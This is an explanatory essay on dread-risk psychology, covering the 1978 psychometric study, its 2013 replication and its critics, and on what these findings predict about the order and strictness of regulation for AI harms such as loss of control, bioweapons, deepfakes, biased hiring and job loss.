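# What dread-risk psychology predicts about which AI harms get regulated

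## How dread, unfamiliarity and control are measured

Risk perception is a field of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and why their judgments differ from the statistics on death and injury. Its best-known finding is that people fear some hazards, nuclear power most of all, far more than the death tolls would suggest, while most are fairly calm about driving, which kills many people every year. The psychologists who measured this in the 1970s and 1980s also argued that people want the strictest regulation for the hazards they dread.

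Governments have to decide which AI harms to regulate, and legislatures don't have time to address them all at once. The candidates include pandemics started with an AI system's help, sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren, and hiring software that wrongly screens out whole groups of applicants. If the psychologists were right, how each harm feels to the public should help predict the order in which legislatures take them up. Testing this requires a way to measure feelings like dread.

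### Why experts and the public disagree

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth. Experts ranked it much lower than the other three groups did, and ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming higher.

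The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' rankings followed those estimates so closely that they seemed to mean annual deaths by "risk". The public's rankings followed the estimates only moderately. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this gap, because lay people who are asked directly for annual deaths give figures fairly close to the technical ones. They seem to mean something more than annual deaths by "risk".

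Part of the extra meaning comes from imagining a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. But disaster can't be the whole explanation, because it plays little part in most of the 30 activities.

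Earlier research used data on existing activities instead of asking people for their opinions. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that societies reach a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so these data would show which trade-offs people accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise his two main results in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can carry about eight times the risk. People also accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

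Starr's assumption is questionable because a society may tolerate a danger that nobody has managed to reduce. When researchers asked people, most thought the present risks of most activities were too high. Their answers also showed that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe mattered, as well as whether people chose the risk.

### The 1978 study, step by step

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the questionnaire study that established the psychometric paradigm. In this method, people rate many hazards on set scales, and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. The 76 respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The 30 items ranged from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

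Some respondents judged each item's risk of death, and others judged its benefit to society. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the others relative to it. All respondents then stated how much safer each item would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. The risk adjustment factor comes from these answers. Finally, respondents rated the items on nine seven-point scales. The instructions compared the exercise to voting on legislation about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, where people have to make a judgment even though nobody has all the facts.

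Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The table lists their nine scales and the average ratings for two of the technologies. The last column gives each scale's correlation with the dread factor across the 30 hazards, known as its loading.

| Scale | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Loading on dread |
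|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 0.65 |
| Immediacy | immediate death or injury | delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | −0.18 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 | −0.10 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | −0.88 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 | −0.31 |
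| Chronic or catastrophic | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | 0.85 |
| Common or dread | people can think about it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | 0.90 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 0.67 |

Respondents rated controllability by judging how far a person exposed to the hazard could avoid death or serious injury through skill or diligence. A driver can brake, but someone living downwind of a reactor can do very little. Warnings about "losing control" of AI usually concern instead whether engineers or governments can direct and stop a system. A person could be confident that they can while feeling personally helpless, or the reverse.

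The researchers next averaged each rating over all respondents, which produced a grid of 30 hazards by nine scales. Many of the scales were correlated. For example, hazards that seemed voluntary also tended to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method that reduces such overlapping scales to a few underlying dimensions. In the 1978 study, two dimensions accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the grid.

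Researchers came to call these dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk when it seems catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and instinctively frightening. It scores high on unknown risk when it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) notes that some later studies added a third dimension for the number of people exposed.

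A hazard's score on either factor is a weighted sum of its standardised ratings:

F(h) = w₁z₁(h) + w₂z₂(h) + … + w₉z₉(h)

zⱼ(h) = (xⱼ(h) − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Here h is the hazard and j is one of the nine scales. xⱼ(h) is the average rating respondents gave the hazard on that scale, mⱼ is the mean of those averages over all 30 hazards, and sⱼ is their standard deviation. So zⱼ(h) measures how far the hazard's rating is from the mean in standard deviations, which keeps a scale with widely spread ratings from outweighing the others. The weight wⱼ comes from the factor analysis. Fox-Glassman and Weber used the principal components version, in which wⱼ is the scale's loading divided by the sum of all nine squared loadings. For dread, that sum is 3.31.

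The 30 hazards averaged 2.84 on the common-or-dread scale, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so nuclear power's rating of 5.28 becomes a z-score of 2.65 and motor vehicles' 2.56 becomes −0.30. On control, nuclear power's rating of 2.19 is 2.37 standard deviations below the mean, which raises its dread score because the weight on control is negative. Adding up all nine terms gives a dread score of about 2.9 for nuclear power and about 0.3 for motor vehicles. Dread, catastrophe and lack of control account for roughly two of nuclear power's 2.9 points. Motor vehicles' dread score is close to that of the average hazard, although the same respondents thought them fairly dangerous, with a perceived risk of 50 against 64 for nuclear power.

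### How well the ratings have held up

People's ranking of these hazards has changed little over time. Fox-Glassman and Weber compared new ratings of perceived risk with ratings from 35 years earlier and found a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Two factors again summarised the nine scales, this time covering 84 percent of the variation.

Their sample was small, though. They recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for paid tasks, and dropped eight for failing attention checks. Of the remaining 75, only 33 rated risk. A little over half of the sample identified as Democrats, which made it more liberal than the country. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the differences between 1978 and 2013 as qualitative. The correlation still shows that two rather different groups of Americans, decades apart, put the same 30 items in much the same order.

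A hazard's ratings on dread and unknown risk can change over time. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk while remaining extreme on dread. A technology can apparently become familiar without becoming less frightening. This matters for AI because some kinds of AI harm are new today but will soon be familiar.

### From dread to a demand for regulation

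In *Perception of risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic wrote that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people think it is, the more they want its current risk reduced, and "the more they want to see strict regulation employed" to reduce it. Slovic and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in their earlier review, where they called dread the most important factor.

Slovic's statement concerns what people want. The dread prediction tested below is that the more dread a harm evokes, the sooner and more strictly governments regulate it. This follows from Slovic's statement only if legislators hear what the public wants and act on it. Clahsen and colleagues say one would expect policymakers in a democracy to be reasonably responsive in this way, but that is only an expectation. Experts could also weaken the link between public dread and regulation. In one set of data from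 the 1980s, the two factors explained between 50 and 61 percent of the variation in lay groups' risk judgments but only about 4 percent in experts' judgments. Public dread may therefore count for much less where agency specialists write the rules.

Unfamiliarity has a smaller role. Fox-Glassman and Weber found in 2013 that perceived risk rose with dread and fell, by about the same amount, as hazards became less well known, contrary to what one might expect. Lennart Sjöberg, the method's most persistent critic, reviewed several decades of work in a 2006 working paper and concluded that novelty carries little weight in perceived risk.

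Unfamiliarity seems to matter more once something has gone wrong. For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would be a warning of worse to come. Their answers correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths, but many people took it as a sign that nobody fully understood the technology, and stricter regulation followed. This implies that a small AI incident could change opinion a great deal if people read it as a sign of something larger.

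### What the critics say

The most serious objection is that averaging ratings across dozens of people hides their disagreements and careless answers, so correlations between means come out much higher than correlations between one person's answers. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) wrote that the model explains only around 20 percent of the variance in unaveraged data. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he called the claim that it explains more a "statistical illusion".

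Slovic's own data partly support him. Across hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. When the researchers compared individuals on one hazard at a time, the typical correlation fell to 0.19. Slovic and colleagues called the individual results "modest support" for the theory. They also noted that this test is hard, because if nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, differences in dread can't explain much about who thinks it risky.

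The best reply came from Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*. They argued that the critics had stopped averaging people's ratings and, at the same time, switched from asking why one hazard seems worse than another to asking why one person worries more than another. An experiment from 1988 separates the two changes. When 96 people judged hazards described by seven characteristics, those characteristics explained a median of 94 percent of the variance in the averaged risk ratings. When the same analysis compared hazards separately for each person, the median fell to 69 percent, a substantial drop but still far above 20 percent.

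Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the relationships and that most critics had also changed the question being studied. A related study, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reports that the factors explain differences between individuals better than earlier work suggested.

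Predicting regulation requires comparing hazards, because the question is why legislators act on one harm before another. Sjöberg's figure is therefore less of a problem here than it first appears. Still, in a survey about a single AI harm, dread may not distinguish well between people who want a law and people who don't. A correlation across 30 hazards also has only 30 data points, so one extreme case such as nuclear power can change it substantially.

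Controllability poses a different problem because it loads on different factors in different studies. In 1978 it loaded mainly on the unknown factor (−0.83, compared with −0.24 on dread), but in 2013 it loaded mainly on dread (−0.88, compared with −0.34 on the unknown factor). *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together for every risk, but for half of these risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Studies applying the method to AI would benefit from reporting control ratings separately as well as within the dread score.

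The dread factor may not even measure an emotion. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave emotionally and neutrally worded questionnaires to 1,838 people from 28 countries. The emotional wording mostly changed ratings of control and choice, and did not change estimates of severity. Griffiths concluded that the factor is mainly an unemotional measure of how bad the consequences would be. If so, people who want strict rules for a dreaded hazard may simply be responding to the size of the possible disaster, which would make their demand seem much less irrational.

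Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, questioned another assumption, that the characteristics belong to the hazard itself. A hazard's position on the map averages the opinions of one group at one time. The Active Club, which ranked nuclear power eighth, would have produced a somewhat different map from the League of Women Voters, and legislators may listen to one group more than the other.

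### Three classes of AI harm

The nine scales capture some differences between AI harms better than others, and sorting the harms into three classes makes the dread prediction easier to test. Catastrophic harm affects very many people at once, such as an AI-enabled pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. Harm with identifiable victims falls on particular people whom others can name and picture, such as a teenager depicted in a sexual deepfake. Diffuse harm, such as biased screening of job applicants or lower wages, spreads thinly over many people, often gradually and with no single, easily traceable cause.

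The prediction is clearest for catastrophic harm, which scores at the top of the catastrophe and severity scales almost by definition and should therefore attract the earliest and strictest rules. Diffuse harm, such as an applicant never getting an interview, should be regulated late. It rarely kills, so it scores low on the severity scale, which runs from "certain not to be fatal" to "certain to be fatal".

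Harm with identifiable victims fits the scheme worst. The 1978 scales have no item for whether people can picture the victim, and a hazard that harms people one at a time is rated as chronic, which is associated with less dread. Taken strictly, the dread prediction ranks a deepfake of one schoolgirl well below a hypothetical pandemic. The classes of harm also overlap, since the diffuse harm done by a biased hiring system gains an identifiable victim when a rejected applicant sues and is named in the news.

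## How people rate AI harms on these scales

The three classes of AI harm come from definitions, and people may not feel about the harms the way those definitions suggest. To check this, researchers have to ask people, but few have had them rate AI on the scales from the 1978 study. In most surveys, people rate only how risky or worrying something is. Two studies do measure dread, but both treat AI as a single hazard.

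### Studies that measure dread

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital threats for overall risk and then on nine items much like the 1978 scales. The exception was that one item measured how many people are exposed instead of whether the hazard kills many at once. The dread score averages five of the items, including control and voluntariness, and the unknown-risk score averages the other four.

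| Threat | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI stands out among the seven threats for its unfamiliarity. Its unknown-risk score is about two standard deviations above the mean, while its dread score is almost exactly average. Carbone and colleagues place it in the high-dread, high-unknown corner of their map, but malware and both kinds of theft score higher on dread. The workers also thought it less risky than every other threat except ordinary browsing.

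This is weak evidence about catastrophic harm, though. The definition the workers read described software that generates text, images and video, such as ChatGPT, but didn't mention any particular harm. One worker may have pictured a wrong answer and another a faked video. The other six threats were all routine cybersecurity problems, so the study can't show how people rate AI relative to something like nuclear power.

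The study gives some support to dread as a measure. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also rated it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven threats and well above the typical 0.19 in Slovic's comparisons of individuals. How unfamiliar workers found generative AI was almost unrelated to how risky they rated it (−0.05).

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, applied all nine original scales to a far larger set of hazards. Their Basel Risk Norms cover 1,004 hazards, including vaccination, nuclear energy and "artificial intelligence". For the norms, 2,360 people rated hazards on the nine scales and another 1,506 rated overall risk. The article doesn't report AI's position, but the data are public. Collection ended in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so AI's score would serve mainly as a baseline.

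In the norms, two dimensions again covered almost 80 percent of the variation, but the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Some scales that should belong to unknown risk, including newness, were at least as strongly associated with the first dimension as with the second. Dread and unfamiliarity are therefore hard to tell apart across a thousand hazards. This is a problem for any theory in which dreaded harms and unfamiliar harms lead to different kinds of law. The Italian data are a partial answer, because generative AI was extreme on one dimension and ordinary on the other.

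Hussain and colleagues also found that the nine scales don't capture all the emotion behind people's risk ratings. The scales explained 82 percent of the variance in average ratings. Adding data on which words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91 percent, and the gain came largely from how emotional and how common the words are. For instance, the scales have no item for disgust or anger, emotions that may matter for sexual deepfakes.

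Newer work has not filled the gap. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", but it takes this premise from theory. The study sorts American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits.

### How risky the public and experts think AI is

Surveys of general risk cover many more specific harms. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years and put them to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 statements, so each statement received about 230 public ratings and 25 expert ratings. Respondents rated how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would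 be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

None of these questions measures dread or controllability. The table lists the statements closest to the harms that legislators are considering.

| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
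| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 24.5 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 35.7 | 68.1 | 42.1 | 29.0 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13.0 | 66.7 | 38.2 | 62.3 |

The public rated AI hiring decisions as risky as AI that humans can no longer control. The destruction of humanity ranked 28th of 71 items, level with AI deciding on loans.

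Across all 71 statements, the public's risk ratings had almost nothing to do with likelihood (a correlation of 0.15), so the general explanation for low ratings can't be that people discount disasters they don't expect. Carelessness probably plays a part in extinction's low rank. The public's average rating of AI destroying humanity was −43, which is about 2.4 on a six-point scale where 1 is the most negative answer. The experts' average was −81. It is hard to believe that many people who read the statement properly thought human extinction was only moderately bad. Careless answers pull averages towards the middle, especially for the most extreme statements, so the low rank of extinction is poor evidence that people are calm about it.

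The questions were about personal risk, and that might also favour everyday harms over catastrophes. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped those answers because they matched the personal ones so closely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of the German public's answers, reports a correlation of 0.93 across statements. People may still worry more about society overall. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., found that 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves. That study, too, measured only general concern. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among its 16 issues.

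### Where experts and the public differ

Experts saw less risk than the public on average (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). This resembles the old disagreement over nuclear power, but the details differ. Experts were less worried than the public about losing control of AI, but they rated criminal misuse as riskier and were much more worried about AI that favours certain groups, a typical diffuse harm.

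The experts of 1979 appeared to judge risk by annual deaths, and no comparable figures exist for most of these statements. The AI experts' risk ratings didn't follow their own estimates of likelihood either (0.04). These experts are also less authoritative than the word "expert" suggests. The researchers recruited them through academic contacts and emails to about 450 people. Most of the 119 lived in Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

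Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and benefit each contribute to a person's overall verdict on AI. Writing V for the verdict, R for perceived risk and B for perceived benefit, all as fractions between −1 and 1, their results are:

Public: V = −0.04 − 0.36R + 0.70B

Experts: V = −0.10 − 0.20R + 0.62B

If perceived benefit stays the same, members of the public who see 10 points more risk are 3.6 points more negative about AI, while experts who see the same increase are about 2 points more negative. The public weighs benefit about twice as heavily as risk, and experts weigh it about three times as heavily. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more than the public does.

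That conclusion depends on comparing people. When the same researchers compared the 71 statements instead, the weight on risk was −0.50 for the public and −0.48 for experts. Benefit still counted slightly more for experts (0.80 against 0.71). In this comparison, which is the relevant one for predicting regulation, experts lower their ratings of risky AI uses about as much as the public does.

The large weight on benefit is a problem for the dread prediction, which doesn't account for benefit. If two harms are equally frightening, but one comes from a useful product and the other from a product nobody defends, legislators will probably find the second much easier to ban.

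In a smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) put the same 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. The Chinese participants saw less risk (3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1). They gave risk and benefit nearly equal weight in their overall judgement (−0.46 and 0.48), while the German participants weighted benefit more heavily (−0.34 and 0.72). If this is right, people in China may be more favourable to AI in general but react more strongly when a use starts to look dangerous.

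The participants were mostly young, educated people recruited through the researchers' personal networks, and only about a dozen in each country rated any one statement. Ratings of single statements can be bizarre. The German participants gave their highest risk rating, 83, to AI increasing social justice, which got only 28 in the national sample. The averages are only slightly more trustworthy.

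### Why "AI" has no single position

Respondents who rate nuclear power probably have roughly the same accident in mind, but "artificial intelligence" covers a much wider range of outcomes. In the German survey, the public's risk ratings ranged from 68 for criminal misuse to −23 for AI being humorous. The same kind of model can screen job applications, which causes a chronic and fairly ordinary harm, and help someone design a pathogen, which would be a new and catastrophic harm.

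A rating of "AI" therefore averages over whatever uses the respondents pictured. Suppose a quarter of the Italian workers had pictured a frightening use and scored it 5.5 on dread, while the others had pictured an everyday one and scored it 4.0. The average would be 4.4, the score that Carbone and colleagues reported, although neither group gave that score.

Some fear of AI, such as fear of AI religious workers, doesn't involve death or disaster, so the 1978 scales would miss most of it. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job needs traits such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have those traits. People feared AI more in jobs where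 the mismatch was larger.

A harm's position also depends on who is rating it. Brauner and colleagues found that older Germans saw more risk in AI and people at ease with technology saw less, but the correlations were weak (0.20 for age and −0.15 for technology readiness). *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, found that being tech-savvy lowers the perceived risk of generative AI and that unfamiliarity raises fear. A 2025 review, *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, also lists familiarity among the main influences, along with trust and privacy. Unfamiliarity hardly mattered in the Italian survey, but its items were mostly about the hazard, such as whether experts understand it, while these studies looked at how much experience the respondent has. If experience is what matters, fear of everyday AI harms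 should fade as more people use the technology.

People also can't fear a harm they never notice. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios based on publicly reported incidents, but set around a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting or using data badly. The study measured awareness and likelihood, not dread, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. An unobservable hazard scores high on unknown risk in a questionnaire because the researcher has just told the respondent about it, while outside the questionnaire it may cause no concern at all.

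### Five harms on the nine scales

The published ratings for specific AI harms measure general risk. The German public rated loss of control at 57, AI hiring decisions at 58 and job destruction at 49. They rated no statement about bioweapons or sexual deepfakes, but they rated criminal misuse, which could include both, at 68.

The scores for the five AI harms below are illustrative guesses at how an average respondent might answer. The figures for nuclear power and motor vehicles are real averages from the 2013 replication by Fox-Glassman and Weber. The table reverses the control and newness scales so that a higher number always means more dread or less knowledge. It uses plain averages, as Carbone and colleagues did, because factor weights depend on which hazards are in the set.

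| A rating of 7 means | Loss of control | AI-enabled bioweapon | Sexual deepfake | Biased hiring | Job loss | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| involuntary | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| uncontrollable | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.81 | 3.59 |
| kills many at once | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| gut-level dread | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| certain to be fatal | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5.71 | 4.68 |
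| Average dread risk | 6.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| delayed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| not known to those exposed | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| not known to science | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| new | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.27 | 2.30 |
| Average unknown risk | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Loss of control and the bioweapon score higher than nuclear power on dread, which was inevitable given how the scales work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists weaponisation among the most severe risks, so experts agree with these ratings at least on weapons.

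The scores for biased hiring are less predictable. It has the lowest dread score in the table but a higher unknown-risk score than the bioweapon. An applicant who never hears back can't tell whether software was responsible, whereas the victims of an epidemic know that they are ill. Biased hiring is therefore a chronic harm but an unfamiliar one. Job loss is closer to a typical familiar harm, because machines were replacing workers long before AI.

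All five harms score high on involuntariness and uncontrollability because the people affected rarely chose the system and can do little to protect themselves. Those two scales therefore barely distinguish AI harms from one another, and given the results of *Public health crisis as a stress test*, they may not belong in the dread score.

The dread score for sexual deepfakes depends on which scales are included. Leaving out involuntariness and uncontrollability lowers it to 2.7, below motor vehicles at 3.8. Leaving out the two scales about killing instead, on the grounds that they make little sense for a harm that seldom kills, raises it to 6.0, above nuclear power at 5.4. Both choices are defensible. Some lists of what makes up dread are longer than the 1978 one. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* includes whether a hazard is inequitable and whether it threatens future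 generations. An item on inequity would raise the score for biased hiring, where unequal treatment is the harm itself.

Even after the scales are settled, it isn't clear whose dread should count. A sexual deepfake can terrify the girl it depicts and her parents, while a respondent with no children may think about it calmly. Averaging over the population hides the ratings of the people most likely to contact a legislator.

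### What the theory predicts

If governments respond to these feelings, the following should be true of AI law:

1. Catastrophic harm gets the strictest rules, such as bans, licences and compulsory safety tests, and gets them early. Earlier or tougher laws on everyday harms would count against this.
2. Unfamiliar harms get precaution and information duties, such as testing, disclosure and incident reporting. When nobody knows how bad a harm could be, finding out is a natural first step. On the illustrative scores this applies to loss of control and, less obviously, to biased hiring.
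3. Chronic, familiar harms get the least law and get it last. Job loss is the clearest case.

The predictions can overlap. Loss of control is both dreaded and unfamiliar, so it could lead to a ban or only to a duty to report incidents, and the theory doesn't predict which. The strictness of a rule is therefore the better test of dread, since unfamiliarity alone could lead to a reporting duty.

The order in which AI harms get regulated should also depend on who writes the rules. German experts rated bias at 62 and loss of control at 44, which suggests that specialists would regulate bias first. The public rated bias at 38 and loss of control at 57, so legislators who follow the public should regulate loss of control first.

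The theory is compatible with almost any regulatory response to sexual deepfakes. A slow, mild response would fit the scores that emphasise killing, and a fast, severe one would fit those that leave it out. Quick laws against deepfakes would therefore be poor evidence for the dread prediction unless its supporters had chosen the scales beforehand.

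## When fear of a hazard becomes support for regulating it

The dread prediction assumes that people who fear a hazard also want the government to restrict it. Much of the early evidence came from the 1978 study, whose respondents wanted the largest safety improvements for the hazards they thought riskiest. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013, that relationship had almost disappeared.

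### How the risk adjustment factor works

The questionnaire explained that zero risk would be ideal but that safety requires sacrifices, as with lower speed limits. It defined a risk as acceptable when reducing it further wouldn't be worth the sacrifice. An unacceptably high risk, the instructions said, calls for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice". Asking people whether a risk is acceptable is therefore also an indirect way of asking them about regulation.

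For each hazard, respondents chose one of three answers, which the researchers turned into a number r:

- It is too risky and would have to be k times safer: r = k
- Its present risk is acceptable: r = 1
- It could be k times riskier and still be acceptable: r = 1/k

The risk adjustment factor (RAF) for a group of n people is the geometric mean of their answers:

RAF = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean limits the effect of a single very large answer. If three people answer 1, 1 and 8, the geometric mean is 2, while the ordinary average is 3.3. Dividing a hazard's perceived risk by its factor gives the level of risk people would accept. Motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and a factor of 7.9, so their acceptable level was 6.3.

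In 1978 the factor rose with perceived risk. Across the 30 hazards, the correlation was 0.66 among respondents who judged risk first and 0.75 among those who judged benefit first. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant.

| Hazard (2013) | Perceived risk | RAF, people who judged risk | RAF, people who judged benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
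| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Police work | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Respondents thought handguns were the riskiest item on the list but wanted almost no change. They wanted larger improvements for food colouring, one of the least risky items, than for nuclear power.

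Dread is no better than perceived risk at predicting how much safer people want a hazard to be. Across the 30 hazards, average gut-level dread ratings correlate at only 0.02 with the first group's risk adjustment factors and 0.09 with the second group's. Commercial aviation ranked second on the dread factor, yet respondents thought it could acceptably be slightly riskier than it is.

Some of these numbers are hard to trust. The 12.1 for skiing comes from only 33 people. If half of them had called its present risk acceptable, the other half would have had to ask for skiing to be about 150 times safer. A few people probably typed very large numbers. But leaving out police work, skiing and motor vehicles doesn't restore the old result. Among the people who judged risk, the correlation with perceived risk drops to about 0.10 and the correlation with dread rises to about 0.28, which is still too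 weak to distinguish from zero with 27 hazards.

### Why the link may have disappeared

In 2013 people called the present risk too high in 26 percent of their judgments, down from 50 percent in 1978, and acceptable in 66 percent, up from 40 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the members of the Oregon League of Women Voters surveyed in 1978, whom the original researchers described as liberal and environmentally minded, may have had stricter standards. They think it more likely that many of the risks had fallen through regulation and better technology. The American smoking rate dropped from 34 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 2011, and firearm deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. Congress tightened the rules on pesticides in 1996, and by 2013 the respondents who had judged risk thought pesticides could be somewhat riskier and still be acceptable.

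This explains why fewer hazards seemed too risky overall, but it explains less well which ones did. Governments regulate cars heavily, and respondents still wanted them to be several times safer. Smoking and handguns stayed near the top of the list of perceived risks, though they should have moved down if people had noticed them getting safer. Benefit doesn't explain the pattern either. In 1978 people accepted somewhat more risk from beneficial activities (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31), but by 2013 this relationship had also disappeared.

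Handguns are the oddest case, because readers might expect such a liberal sample to want more gun control. Perhaps respondents no longer expected any law to make a difference, or perhaps they saw gun ownership as a right. The study can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a person can fear something without asking for a law.

If the regulation explanation is even partly right, fear matters most before a government has acted, while the present risk is still far above what people will accept. AI is in roughly that position today. The 1978 results may therefore be a better guide to AI than the 2013 results, though a sample of 75 people is a weak basis for choosing between them.

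### Perceived risk and support for AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, as did people who knew more about it. Average agreement was above the midpoint of the scale in every country. Left-right ideology and occupation made no difference, even though some jobs are far more exposed to AI than others.

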